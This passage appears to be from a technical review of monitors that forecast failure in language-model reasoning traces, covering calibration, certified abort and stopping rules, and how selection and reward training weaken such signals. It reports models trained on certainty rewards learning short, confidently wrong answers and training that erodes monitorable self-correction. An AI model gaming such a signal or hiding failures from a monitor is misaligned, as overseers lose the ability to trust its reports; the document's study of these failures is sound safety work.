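The builder picks the T that minimises log loss on labelled traces not used to train the probe. With T = 2, an estimate of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.55. The ranking stays the same, so the AUROC does too. Changing the temperature can't correct the halved scores, because an estimate below 0.50 stays below 0.50. Correcting them takes another fitted constant, added to z / T to shift all the estimates up or down.

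### When most alarms are wrong

Suppose 5% of 1,000 traces fail, and a monitor detects 80% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 40 of the 50 failing traces and 95 of the 950 others, so 40 of its 135 alarms, about 30%, are correct. Aborting every flagged trace would lose more than two correct answers for each failure stopped. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 4.2% for half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate.

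If half of the traces failed, 89% of the same monitor's alarms would be right. A probe trained on equal numbers of failures and successes will therefore overestimate the risk where failures are rare. The builder can correct z by adding the change in the log-odds of failure. When the failure rate drops from 50% to 5%, the change is log(0.05/0.95) − log(0.5/0.5) = −2.94, which turns an estimate of 0.89 into 0.30. The correction is valid only if failing and succeeding traces each look the same as before and only their proportions differ.

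### Calibration at each point in the trace

A monitor can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated at every point where it might raise an alarm. Suppose it estimates a 40% risk of failure for 100 traces at token 1,000 and for another 100 at token 10,000. If 20 of the first group and 60 of the second fail, the overall failure rate is 40%, so the monitor looks perfectly calibrated. But it would abort traces too readily at token 1,000 and too reluctantly at token 10,000.

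Zhao measured calibration at each step on 300 GSM8K problems, using a formula that turns the average log-probability of a step's tokens into a confidence. The ECE rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, probably more because of which traces were still running than because of any change in the model's confidence. At the first step, every confidence value lay between 0.802 and 0.818, while 63% of the answers were right, and that gap accounts for nearly all of the ECE. Average confidence hardly changed in later steps, so an ECE of 0.312 implies that only about half of the traces that reached the eighth step were right. Few traces got that far (42 according to one of the paper's tables and 25 according to another).

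The direction of the trend also depends on the formula. Another formula Zhao tried gave values from 0.475 to 0.500 at the first step, and with it the same fall in accuracy would probably have made calibration look better. The result is still a good reason not to convert scores to risk in the same way throughout a trace. A builder can fit T and the added constant separately at each checkpoint, using only traces that are still running there, though there may be too few at late checkpoints.

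### A limit on aborted successes

Even with accurate estimates, an operator doesn't know how many good runs a monitor will abort if it checks them repeatedly. *Doomed from the Start* addresses this for agents with a five-step procedure that sets thresholds so that a chosen share of the runs that would succeed passes every check.

1. Train a probe for each of the first six rounds of a run, where a round is one action by the agent and the reply it gets. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the action and estimates the risk of failure.
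2. Choose a *recall budget* for each round, the minimum share of would-be successes that must pass that round's check. The options range from 85% to 100%.
3. Set each threshold on labelled runs, as low as possible while still meeting the budget with 95% confidence. The confidence limit comes from an exact binomial formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound. If 98 of 100 successful runs pass, for example, the bound is 93.8%, which satisfies a budget of 90% but not one of 95%.
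4. Try all 46,656 combinations of budgets on other labelled runs. Among those whose overall success recall is at least two percentage points above the target, choose the one that saves the most tokens.
5. For a formal guarantee, freeze the thresholds and test the complete rule once on fresh runs. If the lower bound on success recall is below the target, abort nothing.

The search in step 4 uses overall recall because losses at different rounds can add up. Suppose two checks each pass 98 of 100 runs that would have succeeded. If both reject the same two runs, 98 remain, but if they reject different runs, only 96 do. With six such checks, as few as 88 could remain.

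The researchers tested the rule on TextCraft, where the agent makes items by following recipes, and WebShop, where it buys a product that matches a request. They recorded 800 runs for each combination of task and model. The table gives the percentage of generated tokens saved.

| Task and model | Best single check, 90% recall | Six checks, 90% recall | Six checks, 95% recall | Six checks, 97% recall |
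|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1 | 60.2 | 45.0 | 31.6 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 34.7 | 17.2 | 6.9 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9 | 47.3 | 26.8 | 14.8 |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2 | 35.9 | 20.6 | 11.3 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8 | 24.7 | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 54.9 | 41.5 | 26.4 |

Checking in several rounds saves more than checking once because the search can set a strict threshold in rounds where the probe is uninformative and a lenient one where it is reliable. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the probe's AUROC was only 0.59 in the first round but 0.90 in the third.

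These savings come from rules that went through step 4 but not step 5, so they carry no formal guarantee. Average recall was close to the target, but individual rules could miss it. In a separate test of one combination, the researchers repeated the procedure on 20 random splits of the data. Depending on the target, one to four of the 20 rules fell below it with the two-point margin, and six to 12 did without the margin.

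The certificate in step 5 needs a lot of data. If all n successful runs in the fresh sample survive, the 95% lower bound on recall is

0.05^(1/n).

A 98% guarantee requires at least 149 successes, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 299. An agent that succeeds half the time needs about 600 labelled runs to produce 299 successes. If the rule then saves 20% of tokens, it needs about 3,000 later runs to save as many tokens as the labelled runs used.

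These numbers are minimums because they assume that the rule aborts no successful run in the sample. A rule with an observed recall of 92% would need more than 600 successes to certify 90% recall. The formula also treats the successes as independent, but the recorded runs consisted of four or eight attempts at each task, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Such a sample contains less information than its size suggests, so the safest certificate would use one run per task.

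When data are scarce, the rule aborts very few runs. On household tasks in a simulated environment, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 runs, and the rule saved 2% to 4% of tokens.

A less cautious threshold meets the target on average over possible calibration sets, rather than with 95% confidence for the set in hand. For a single check with a target of 95%, *Doomed from the Start* found that this saved more but gave average recall of 93.3% and 94.0% for two of the three models, while the binomial bound gave 96.6% to 97.7%. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) proves a guarantee that holds on average and notes that the rule from any one calibration set may still exceed the permitted risk. An operator who calibrates once and then serves millions of requests should prefer the guarantee with 95% confidence.

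### Guarantees for stopping and answering

Related methods end the reasoning early and usually make the model answer, instead of discarding the run. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for giving up on questions that the model is unlikely to solve. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) limits how many answers a stopping rule changes from right to wrong. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) uses no labelled calibration questions.

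| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| *Doomed from the Start*, with certificate | With 95% confidence, at least the chosen share of would-be successes survives all checks | Fresh runs are independent and come from the same distribution as later ones |
| Wang and colleagues | With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss from stopping is at most ε | Same distribution; the loss moves in one direction as the threshold rises |
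| Dong and colleagues | With probability at least 95%, the rule loses at most the chosen share of all questions | Calibration questions and later ones are independent draws from the same distribution |
| Lee and colleagues | The chance that the alarm ever fires is at most α | The monitored signal has no systematic drift towards the alarm |

*Conformal Thinking* uses two confidence thresholds. The model stops and answers if its confidence in its current answer reaches the upper threshold, and gives up if its confidence falls below the lower one. The lower threshold rises as the trace gets longer. With only the upper threshold, a trace that never reached it could run to the token limit. In tests with Qwen3-8B, the lower threshold saved tokens at similar accuracy when at least half of the questions were too hard for the model, but it added little when the model could solve three-quarters of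 them.

Stopping at the upper threshold incurs a loss of 1 if the answer is wrong. Giving up at the lower threshold incurs a loss equal to the share of remaining checkpoints, including the current one, at which the model would have had the right answer. If the model would have been right only at the last of ten remaining checkpoints, the loss is just 0.1. A 5% limit on this loss is therefore a much weaker requirement than 95% success recall.

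To account for the limited number of calibration questions, n, the researchers add

√(log(1/δ) / (2n))

to the measured loss and accept a threshold only if the total is at most ε. With 50 questions and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.17, so no target below 17% is achievable even for a rule that makes no mistakes. On AIME problems, thresholds chosen with this correction kept the loss on new questions below the target, while those chosen without it often did not. The correction applies to one threshold fixed in advance, though, and the researchers did not enlarge it to allow for searching over several signals and thresholds.

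Wang and colleagues set the upper threshold before adding the lower one, which can break the upper threshold's guarantee. Suppose 100 traces would stop with an answer, ten of them wrong. If the lower threshold first removes one wrong trace and 45 right ones, nine of the remaining 54 are wrong, and the error rate rises from 10% to 17%. They expect this only when conditions change so much that the lower threshold removes mostly good traces.

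Dong and colleagues count a question as lost if full reasoning answers it correctly and early stopping does not. They test thresholds from the most cautious to the most aggressive, and stop at the first that fails. A threshold passes if a rule that loses more than the target share of questions would be unlikely to lose so few in the test. With no losses, 59 questions are enough for a 5% target because 0.95^59 is just below 0.05. The correction term in *Conformal Thinking* would require 600. When Dong and colleagues replaced their exact test with one based on the looser inequality behind that correction term, the average saving of their trained stopping rule fell from 22.7% to 0.9%.

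Limiting losses to 5% of all questions also doesn't guarantee 95% success recall. If full reasoning solves 60% of the questions, the rule can lose up to one in 12 of those successes and still meet the limit.

Dong and colleagues compared the trained rule with a fixed token limit certified to the same 5% target. Over 15 combinations of model and task, the fixed limit saved 20.5% of tokens on average, nearly as much as the trained rule. The trained rule saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the fixed limit on open-ended mathematics with Qwen3 models, but 4 to 14 points less on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. This comparison is useful for judging any such method, because a certificate limits the harm a monitor can do without showing that the monitor is worth building.

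### A guarantee without calibration data

Lee and colleagues' method, CES, treats evidence as winnings from a series of bets. After each paragraph of reasoning, the model gives an interim answer, and the signal measures how many paragraphs in a row have produced the same one. CES keeps two accounts, each starting at 1. One grows when the signal is above its recent average, and a large balance means "stop and answer". The other grows when the signal falls, and a large balance means "give up". After t paragraphs, each balance is

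E = (1 + λ₁φ₁) × (1 + λ₂φ₂) × … × (1 + λₜφₜ),

where φ is the latest evidence, from −1 to 1, and λ is the stake, from 0 to 0.5. The method sets each stake from earlier evidence only.

If the signal has no tendency to move in the direction of a bet, the account cannot grow on average. By *Ville's inequality*, the chance that its balance ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 0.1, the alarm fires at a balance of 10. Seven consecutive falls in the signal are enough to trigger it, because the first stake is zero and each of the next six falls multiplies the balance by 1.5, bringing it to 11.4. The limit covers the whole trace, so it holds even with a check after every paragraph.

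This guarantee covers the signal, not the answer. Interim answers usually stabilize as a trace proceeds, whether right or wrong, so the no-drift assumption rarely holds for the account that stops and answers. Lee and colleagues give a relaxed limit for this case, α multiplied by a constant that they estimate from the data. The constant ranged from 158 to 1,118, so even at α = 0.01 the limit is above 100% and therefore uninformative.

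Across three models and four sets of mathematics problems, an average of 26% of all traces at α = 0.1 stopped early on a wrong answer that the full trace would have corrected. These made up 36% of the traces that would have ended correctly if left to finish. At α = 0.01, the figures were 14% and 19%. Lee and colleagues recommend adding a calibration step when an operator needs a strict limit on wrong answers, which brings back the need for labelled data.

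CES may still be useful as a stopping rule. When limited to half the usual tokens, it reached 57.4% accuracy, compared with 44.1% for the best version of *Conformal Thinking* with 50 calibration questions. Full reasoning reached 72.6%.

### Why agreeing answers are not enough

An uncalibrated rule can fail badly even when its signal looks sensible. For example, stopping once a model has given the same answer several times looks sensible because many traces find the right answer early. In a retrospective analysis on MATH-500, *Settle* (2026) found that 84% to 88% of traces reached a right answer early and gave it at every later check. Half of those traces reached it within the first fifth to third of the trace.

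A rule that runs while the model is still reasoning can't check whether the current answer will last. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) simulated a rule that stops when three consecutive interim answers agree and the model's confidence in them is high. It fired on 1,477 of 1,500 traces, and 50.5% of the answers were right, compared with 90.7% when the same traces ran to completion. The rule saved an average of 3,301 tokens per trace, or about 8,200 tokens for each right answer lost. Even the least favourable version of CoDE-Stop in its original tests saved about 58,000 tokens for each right answer lost.

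Calibration would have revealed the problem before deployment. Dong and colleagues tested a rule based on agreement and required it to lose at most 5% of questions. To meet that requirement, the rule had to wait so long that it saved less than a fixed token limit did in 14 of 15 settings.

### What breaks a guarantee

The clearest risk is applying a calibrated rule to a new task. Dong and colleagues calibrated rules on one set of questions and applied them to another with the same model. The trained rule and the fixed token limit each exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 such transfers, with losses as high as 45.0% and 50.8%, respectively. Most of these failures occurred when the calibration questions needed less reasoning than the new ones. For example, a trained rule calibrated on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B lost 21.6% of MATH-500 questions. Moving from long problems to short ones was usually safe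 but wasteful, because the rules waited longer than necessary. After recalibration on the new task, the average loss was below the target in all 44 cases.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* limits how much the expected risk can rise when conditions change. The rise is at most d, the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. With a target risk of 5% and d = 0.2, the expected risk is at most 25%. Operators rarely know d, so this limit is more useful as a warning than for setting a threshold.

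A new model invalidates the guarantee too, even on the same task. A probe has to be retrained because its weights apply to one model's hidden states. Rules that use only confidence can still run on the new model, but Lee and colleagues found that *Conformal Thinking* thresholds calibrated on Qwen3-8B gave a much worse balance of accuracy and token use on other models. *Doomed from the Start* advises refitting the probes and thresholds on new labelled runs whenever conditions change.

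A guarantee calibrated for a single check no longer holds when the check is repeated. A guarantee calibrated for the complete rule covers all the checks in that rule, but not any the operator adds later.

Repeated testing during development causes a similar problem. If an operator tests five unsafe rules on the same fresh sample at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes can reach 25%. The operator should either test a single rule fixed in advance or divide the permitted 5% error among the five tests.

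Dong and colleagues recommend regular audits after deployment to detect a broken guarantee. In each audit, the model also finishes its reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers. If the share of lost questions is above the target, the operator recalibrates. Until at least 59 labelled questions from the new workload are available, the procedure lets every trace run to the end.

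## Whether the signals survive optimisation

Most of the tests in earlier sections measured a signal on traces that nobody had selected or trained to score well on it. Three pressures can weaken a signal once people start using it:

- *Selection*: an operator generates several traces and keeps the one with the best score.
- *Reward*: a developer trains the model to produce traces with better scores.
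- *Ordinary further training*: a developer updates the model for other reasons, and a monitor built for the old version no longer fits.

All of these can happen without the model intending to deceive. Selecting by score favours outputs that scored high by luck, rewarding high scores makes them more common whatever their cause, and any update can change what a score means.

### Choosing the best-scoring trace

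Suppose that a model's attempts at one problem fall into three groups.

| Attempt | Share of attempts | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 0.80 |
| Wrong and hesitant | 35% | 0.40 |
| Wrong and confident | 5% | 0.95 |

The score has an AUROC of 0.88, because right attempts outrank 35 of every 40 wrong ones. If the operator keeps the most confident of N attempts, the chance of a right answer is 0.95^N − 0.35^N, which is 60% for one attempt, 80% for four, 44% for 16 and 4% for 64. The chance eventually falls, even though the model and the signal stay the same, because more attempts make a confident mistake more likely, and a confident mistake always scores higher than a right answer.

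A fixed threshold puts less optimisation pressure on the signal. If the operator restarts until an attempt scores above 0.70, the accepted answer is right 92% of the time, regardless of the number of restarts. The danger is with problems the model never solves, because any attempt accepted on them is wrong. If 5% of attempts at such a problem score above 0.70, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten will.

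The evidence on using these signals to select reasoning is mixed. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) selected reasoning by self-certainty, which measures how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform. This improved results on GSM8K, with proportional gains on 100 problems translated into Danish. Using Yuan and colleagues' probe to choose among up to 12 attempts didn't improve results much or make them much worse. Fu and colleagues found that keeping only the most confident tenth of one model's traces made results worse.

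Voting is safer than taking the highest-scoring answer, because one confident mistake can't outweigh many right answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that a vote weighted by the model's stated confidence had higher average accuracy on seven question sets than choosing the most confident answer.

### What a reward for confidence teaches

Reinforcement learning samples outputs from a model, scores them with a reward, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Let s be the model's confidence that its answer is right, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the reward rises with s, the best policy is s = 1 for every answer. This remains true if the reward also includes correctness, as in Y + λs with λ above zero, because a higher s still increases the reward whether the answer is right or wrong. At the optimum, right and wrong answers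 have the same confidence, so the signal's AUROC is 0.5.

Damani and colleagues use a different reward,

R = Y − (s − Y)²,

which subtracts the squared error that the Brier score averages. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²] = 2ps − s² = p² − (s − p)².

The last term is zero when s = p, so the model does best by reporting an honest confidence, and its average reward is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, reporting 80% confidence gives an average reward of 0.64, while claiming certainty gives 0.60.

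The reward needs both parts. With the squared error alone, a model that states its true probability p of being correct receives −p(1 − p) on average. That is −0.16 for the 80% answer but zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration had this flaw.

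Log loss cannot replace the squared error either. A model that reports its true chance p of being right would then receive an average reward of p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative for any p between zero and about 0.65. An answer that is certain to be wrong would receive zero, which is more than an answer with a 60% chance of being right would receive on average.

The proof concerns a confidence that the model states along with its answer, whereas after an early forecast the model can still change the outcome. Once it has committed to a forecast s, its expected reward is 2ps − s², so raising its chance of success p from 0.1 to 0.6 adds only s. If the forecast was 0.1, the gain is 0.1, compared with 0.5 under a reward for correctness alone, so a model that has predicted its own failure has little incentive to recover. If the reward were the squared error penalty alone, failure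 would earn a higher reward than recovery after any forecast below 0.5. Multiplying the squared error by a small weight, such as 0.1, restores most of the incentive to recover and leaves s = p as the best forecast.

### Training on certainty alone

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems, rewarding it only for its own certainty. They tried four measures of certainty, including self-certainty and low token entropy, and compared them with a reward for passing the problems' tests.

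| | Early in training | Reward for passing tests, step 100 | Certainty rewards, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | about 7,300 | about 5,300 | 731 to 1,049 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 24.5 | 30.6 to 36.2 |
| Density of reasoning-related words | 12.5 | 11.4 | 4.2 to 5.3 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.017 to 0.030 |

The certainty rewards improved accuracy at first. With the low-entropy reward, accuracy on a set of recent programming problems peaked at 16.6% at step 30, above the 15.4% that the test-based reward reached at step 100. Further training made the models worse, and accuracy with the self-certainty reward had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. The models had learned to write short answers, which score as more certain however hard the problem is.

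Jin and colleagues then tested how well certainty separated right answers from wrong ones. They sampled eight responses per problem at step 105 and calculated the rank-biserial correlation, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1. For all four measures, the correlation was weaker in the model trained on self-certainty than in the one trained on test results. Confidence had risen for right and wrong answers alike, so the two groups overlapped more. This is the most direct evidence in this section that rewarding a signal makes it a worse predictor of errors. But it comes mainly from a very small model, and the measures use the whole response rather than a prefix.

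The damage also became harder to reverse as training on self-certainty continued. Jin and colleagues took models trained this way and trained them for 40 more steps with the test-based reward. The model from step 50 reached 15.1% accuracy, about the same as training on test results from the beginning. The model from step 105 reached only 12.0%.

### Rewarding certainty only when the answer is right

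A common safeguard is to reward certainty only in traces that end in a correct answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) separates methods that keep a correctness signal from those that reward certainty alone, and warns that minimising entropy may eventually make models overconfident and degrade their reasoning.

The safeguard removes any gain from a confident wrong answer, but it doesn't make the model's confidence match its chance of being right. In its simplest form, the reward is Y(1 + λs), where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, s is the model's confidence, and λ is a positive weight. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is p(1 + λs), which rises with s whenever p is above zero. A model that can't tell in advance which of its answers are right therefore does best by being confident in all of them.

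Two methods from 2026 use rewards of this kind. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InfoDensity*, reward traces whose entropy falls early and stays low. They divide a trace into T chunks of 50 tokens, compute the average entropy of each, and replace each value with the highest value from that chunk onwards. The quality score is

1 − (sum of the replaced values) / (T log 20),

where log 20 is the highest possible entropy over the 20 tokens used in the calculation. Suppose that four chunks have entropies of 1.0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. The replaced values are 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and the score is 0.80. The method multiplies this by a factor that favours shorter traces, and gives wrong traces nothing.

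For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, average accuracy on four sets of mathematics and science questions rose from 36.5% to 50.8%, while average length fell from 11,100 tokens to 7,500, so the collapse that Jin and colleagues found is not inevitable. Accuracy fell to about 37% in one run because the length penalty was excessive, not because of the entropy term. The experiments measured accuracy and length after training, but not how well entropy still predicts errors.

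*ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up the drops in entropy from one token to the next, and rewards the total only in correct traces. A second stage of training rewards shorter responses. The accuracy of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five question sets and four training runs, rose from 63.0% to 66.1%.

A model rewarded for drops in entropy could raise its entropy just to lower it again. Jiang and colleagues looked for this on GSM8K and concluded that it had not happened, because the total rise in entropy stayed about equal to the total rewarded drop and entropy changed direction less often. Neither result is good evidence. Over a long trace, total rises and total drops must be nearly equal, however much the entropy cycles. Entropy changed direction 610 times per trace, compared with 1,013 under correctness-only training, but the traces were also shorter.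 Based on average response lengths, the rate was about 0.46 changes per token with the reward for drops and 0.44 with correctness-only training. A better test would be whether entropy drops still separate right traces from wrong ones, which the main experiments don't report.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

RLCR trains a model to state a numerical confidence after its answer. The reward is Y − (s − Y)², where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and s is the stated confidence. Damani and colleagues used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Some questions lacked one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so the model had good reason to be unsure.

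| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, six other sets | ECE, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Here the signal improved under training, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also kept its AUROC on question sets not used in training, although its calibration was much worse there. The separate classifier is a fine-tuned copy of the original model that reads the finished solution. RLCR also scores finished answers, so neither method gives an early warning. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 and RLCR had 0.67, so training the model to report its confidence isn't always better than adding a monitor.

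Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, come closer to early warning because they reward confidence at several points within a trace. At each point, their method, RLCM, makes the model answer immediately several times and records the share of right answers. A small neural network reads the hidden state and learns to predict that share. The reward for the whole trace is

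R = ±1 + λ × (average confidence at good points − average confidence at bad points),

where the first term is +1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and a point is good if at least half of the immediate answers there are right. The network therefore predicts whether the model could answer correctly now, not whether it will end correctly if it continues.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in this way and measured calibration again on five sets of mathematics problems. The average ECE was 0.091, compared with 0.130 after correctness-only training and 0.101 before either kind of training. Accuracy was nearly the same after both, at 61.8% and 62.1%. The main results don't include an AUROC, but weighting votes by confidence improved on a majority vote by 1.5 percentage points with RLCM, compared with 0.4 with correctness-only training.

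The network kept learning while the model changed, so this result doesn't show that a fixed probe would have stayed accurate. It does suggest that a developer can train on a probe's output without making it unreliable, if the probe keeps learning as the model changes and the reward depends on correctness at each point.

The same experiments show that a sound reward may still fail in practice. Wang and colleagues tested a version that penalised the squared error of the network's confidence only at the end of the trace. Its ECE on AIME 2025 was 0.317, nearly all from overconfidence. Applying the same penalty throughout the trace reduced this to 0.171, and RLCM's reward reduced it to 0.123. The derivation assumes that the model can set s directly, but here it could affect s only through its hidden states. One score per trace may also be too little feedback to learn from.

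### When ordinary training leaves a monitor behind

Correctness-only training can change the warning signal even though it doesn't use it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a larger fall in entropy during such training was associated with worse calibration, but that accuracy can keep improving without a loss of entropy. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, correctness-only training reduced the already low AUROC of stated confidence from 0.54 to 0.50 on HotpotQA and from 0.56 to 0.47 in the version trained on mathematics.

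Training can also change text signals. Wang and colleagues counted expressions of uncertainty in traces on AIME 2025 and found that training only for correctness had markedly reduced self-correction. A monitor that counts retractions would raise fewer alarms on the trained model, whether or not the model made fewer mistakes.

Some of this drift is easy to repair. If an update halves every entropy value, the ranking stays the same and halving the threshold restores the alarm. If the update instead makes the entropy values of right and wrong traces overlap completely, no threshold can separate them.

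None of the studies in this section froze a failure monitor, trained the model further, and then measured the monitor's AUROC and lead time again. Yuan and colleagues say they did not test fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on their probe's signal, and suggest that such training might help models act on the errors their hidden states reveal. Their probe for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B worked fairly well, but they fitted a new probe to that model, so the result shows only that a reasoning model can have such a signal. The evidence on early failure forecasts is therefore indirect, and comes mostly from finished answers and measures of whole-trace confidence.

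### When the written reasoning changes

A penalty on the written reasoning could change what a model writes without making its answers more accurate. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that words of doubt such as "guess" and "stuck" predict errors. If a developer penalised these words because they look bad, the model could learn to avoid them and still make the same mistakes.

Text monitors may lose information even if nobody trains on the text. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, warns that AI systems may become harder to monitor. If a model works out more of an answer internally, the text contains fewer intermediate steps for a monitor to check, and the first visible sign of failure may be the answer itself. Hidden states and token probabilities might still give a warning.

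### Checks for each update

A developer should keep at least one signal out of both training and selection, and it should come from a different source than the signals in use, because related signals change together. When Jin and colleagues trained on each of their four certainty measures separately, self-certainty rose and entropy fell every time. Token entropy would therefore be a poor check on a model trained for self-certainty. A hidden-state probe might be better, though it too can change when the model does.

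After each update, the developer should run the new model on a fixed set of problems with known answers, let every trace finish, and score the traces with the old monitor and threshold. The developer should then measure the monitor's AUROC (overall and within problems), false-alarm rate, success recall and lead time, as well as the average scores of right and wrong traces separately. If both averages have moved but the AUROC has held, recalibration is enough. If the AUROC has fallen, the developer can train a new probe on the new model. If the new probe also performs poorly, the signal itself has probably weakened.

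The test needs enough failures to detect a decline. With 200 right and 200 wrong traces, all from different problems, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.04, so the test could not distinguish a fall of 0.02 from noise. As the model improves, the developer will need more or harder problems to collect 200 failures.

An operator who selects among attempts should also plot accuracy against the number of attempts. If accuracy falls as attempts are added, the selection is favouring confident mistakes, and the operator should use fewer attempts or switch to a vote. The problems used in any of these tests must be kept out of later training, or the model may answer them from memory.
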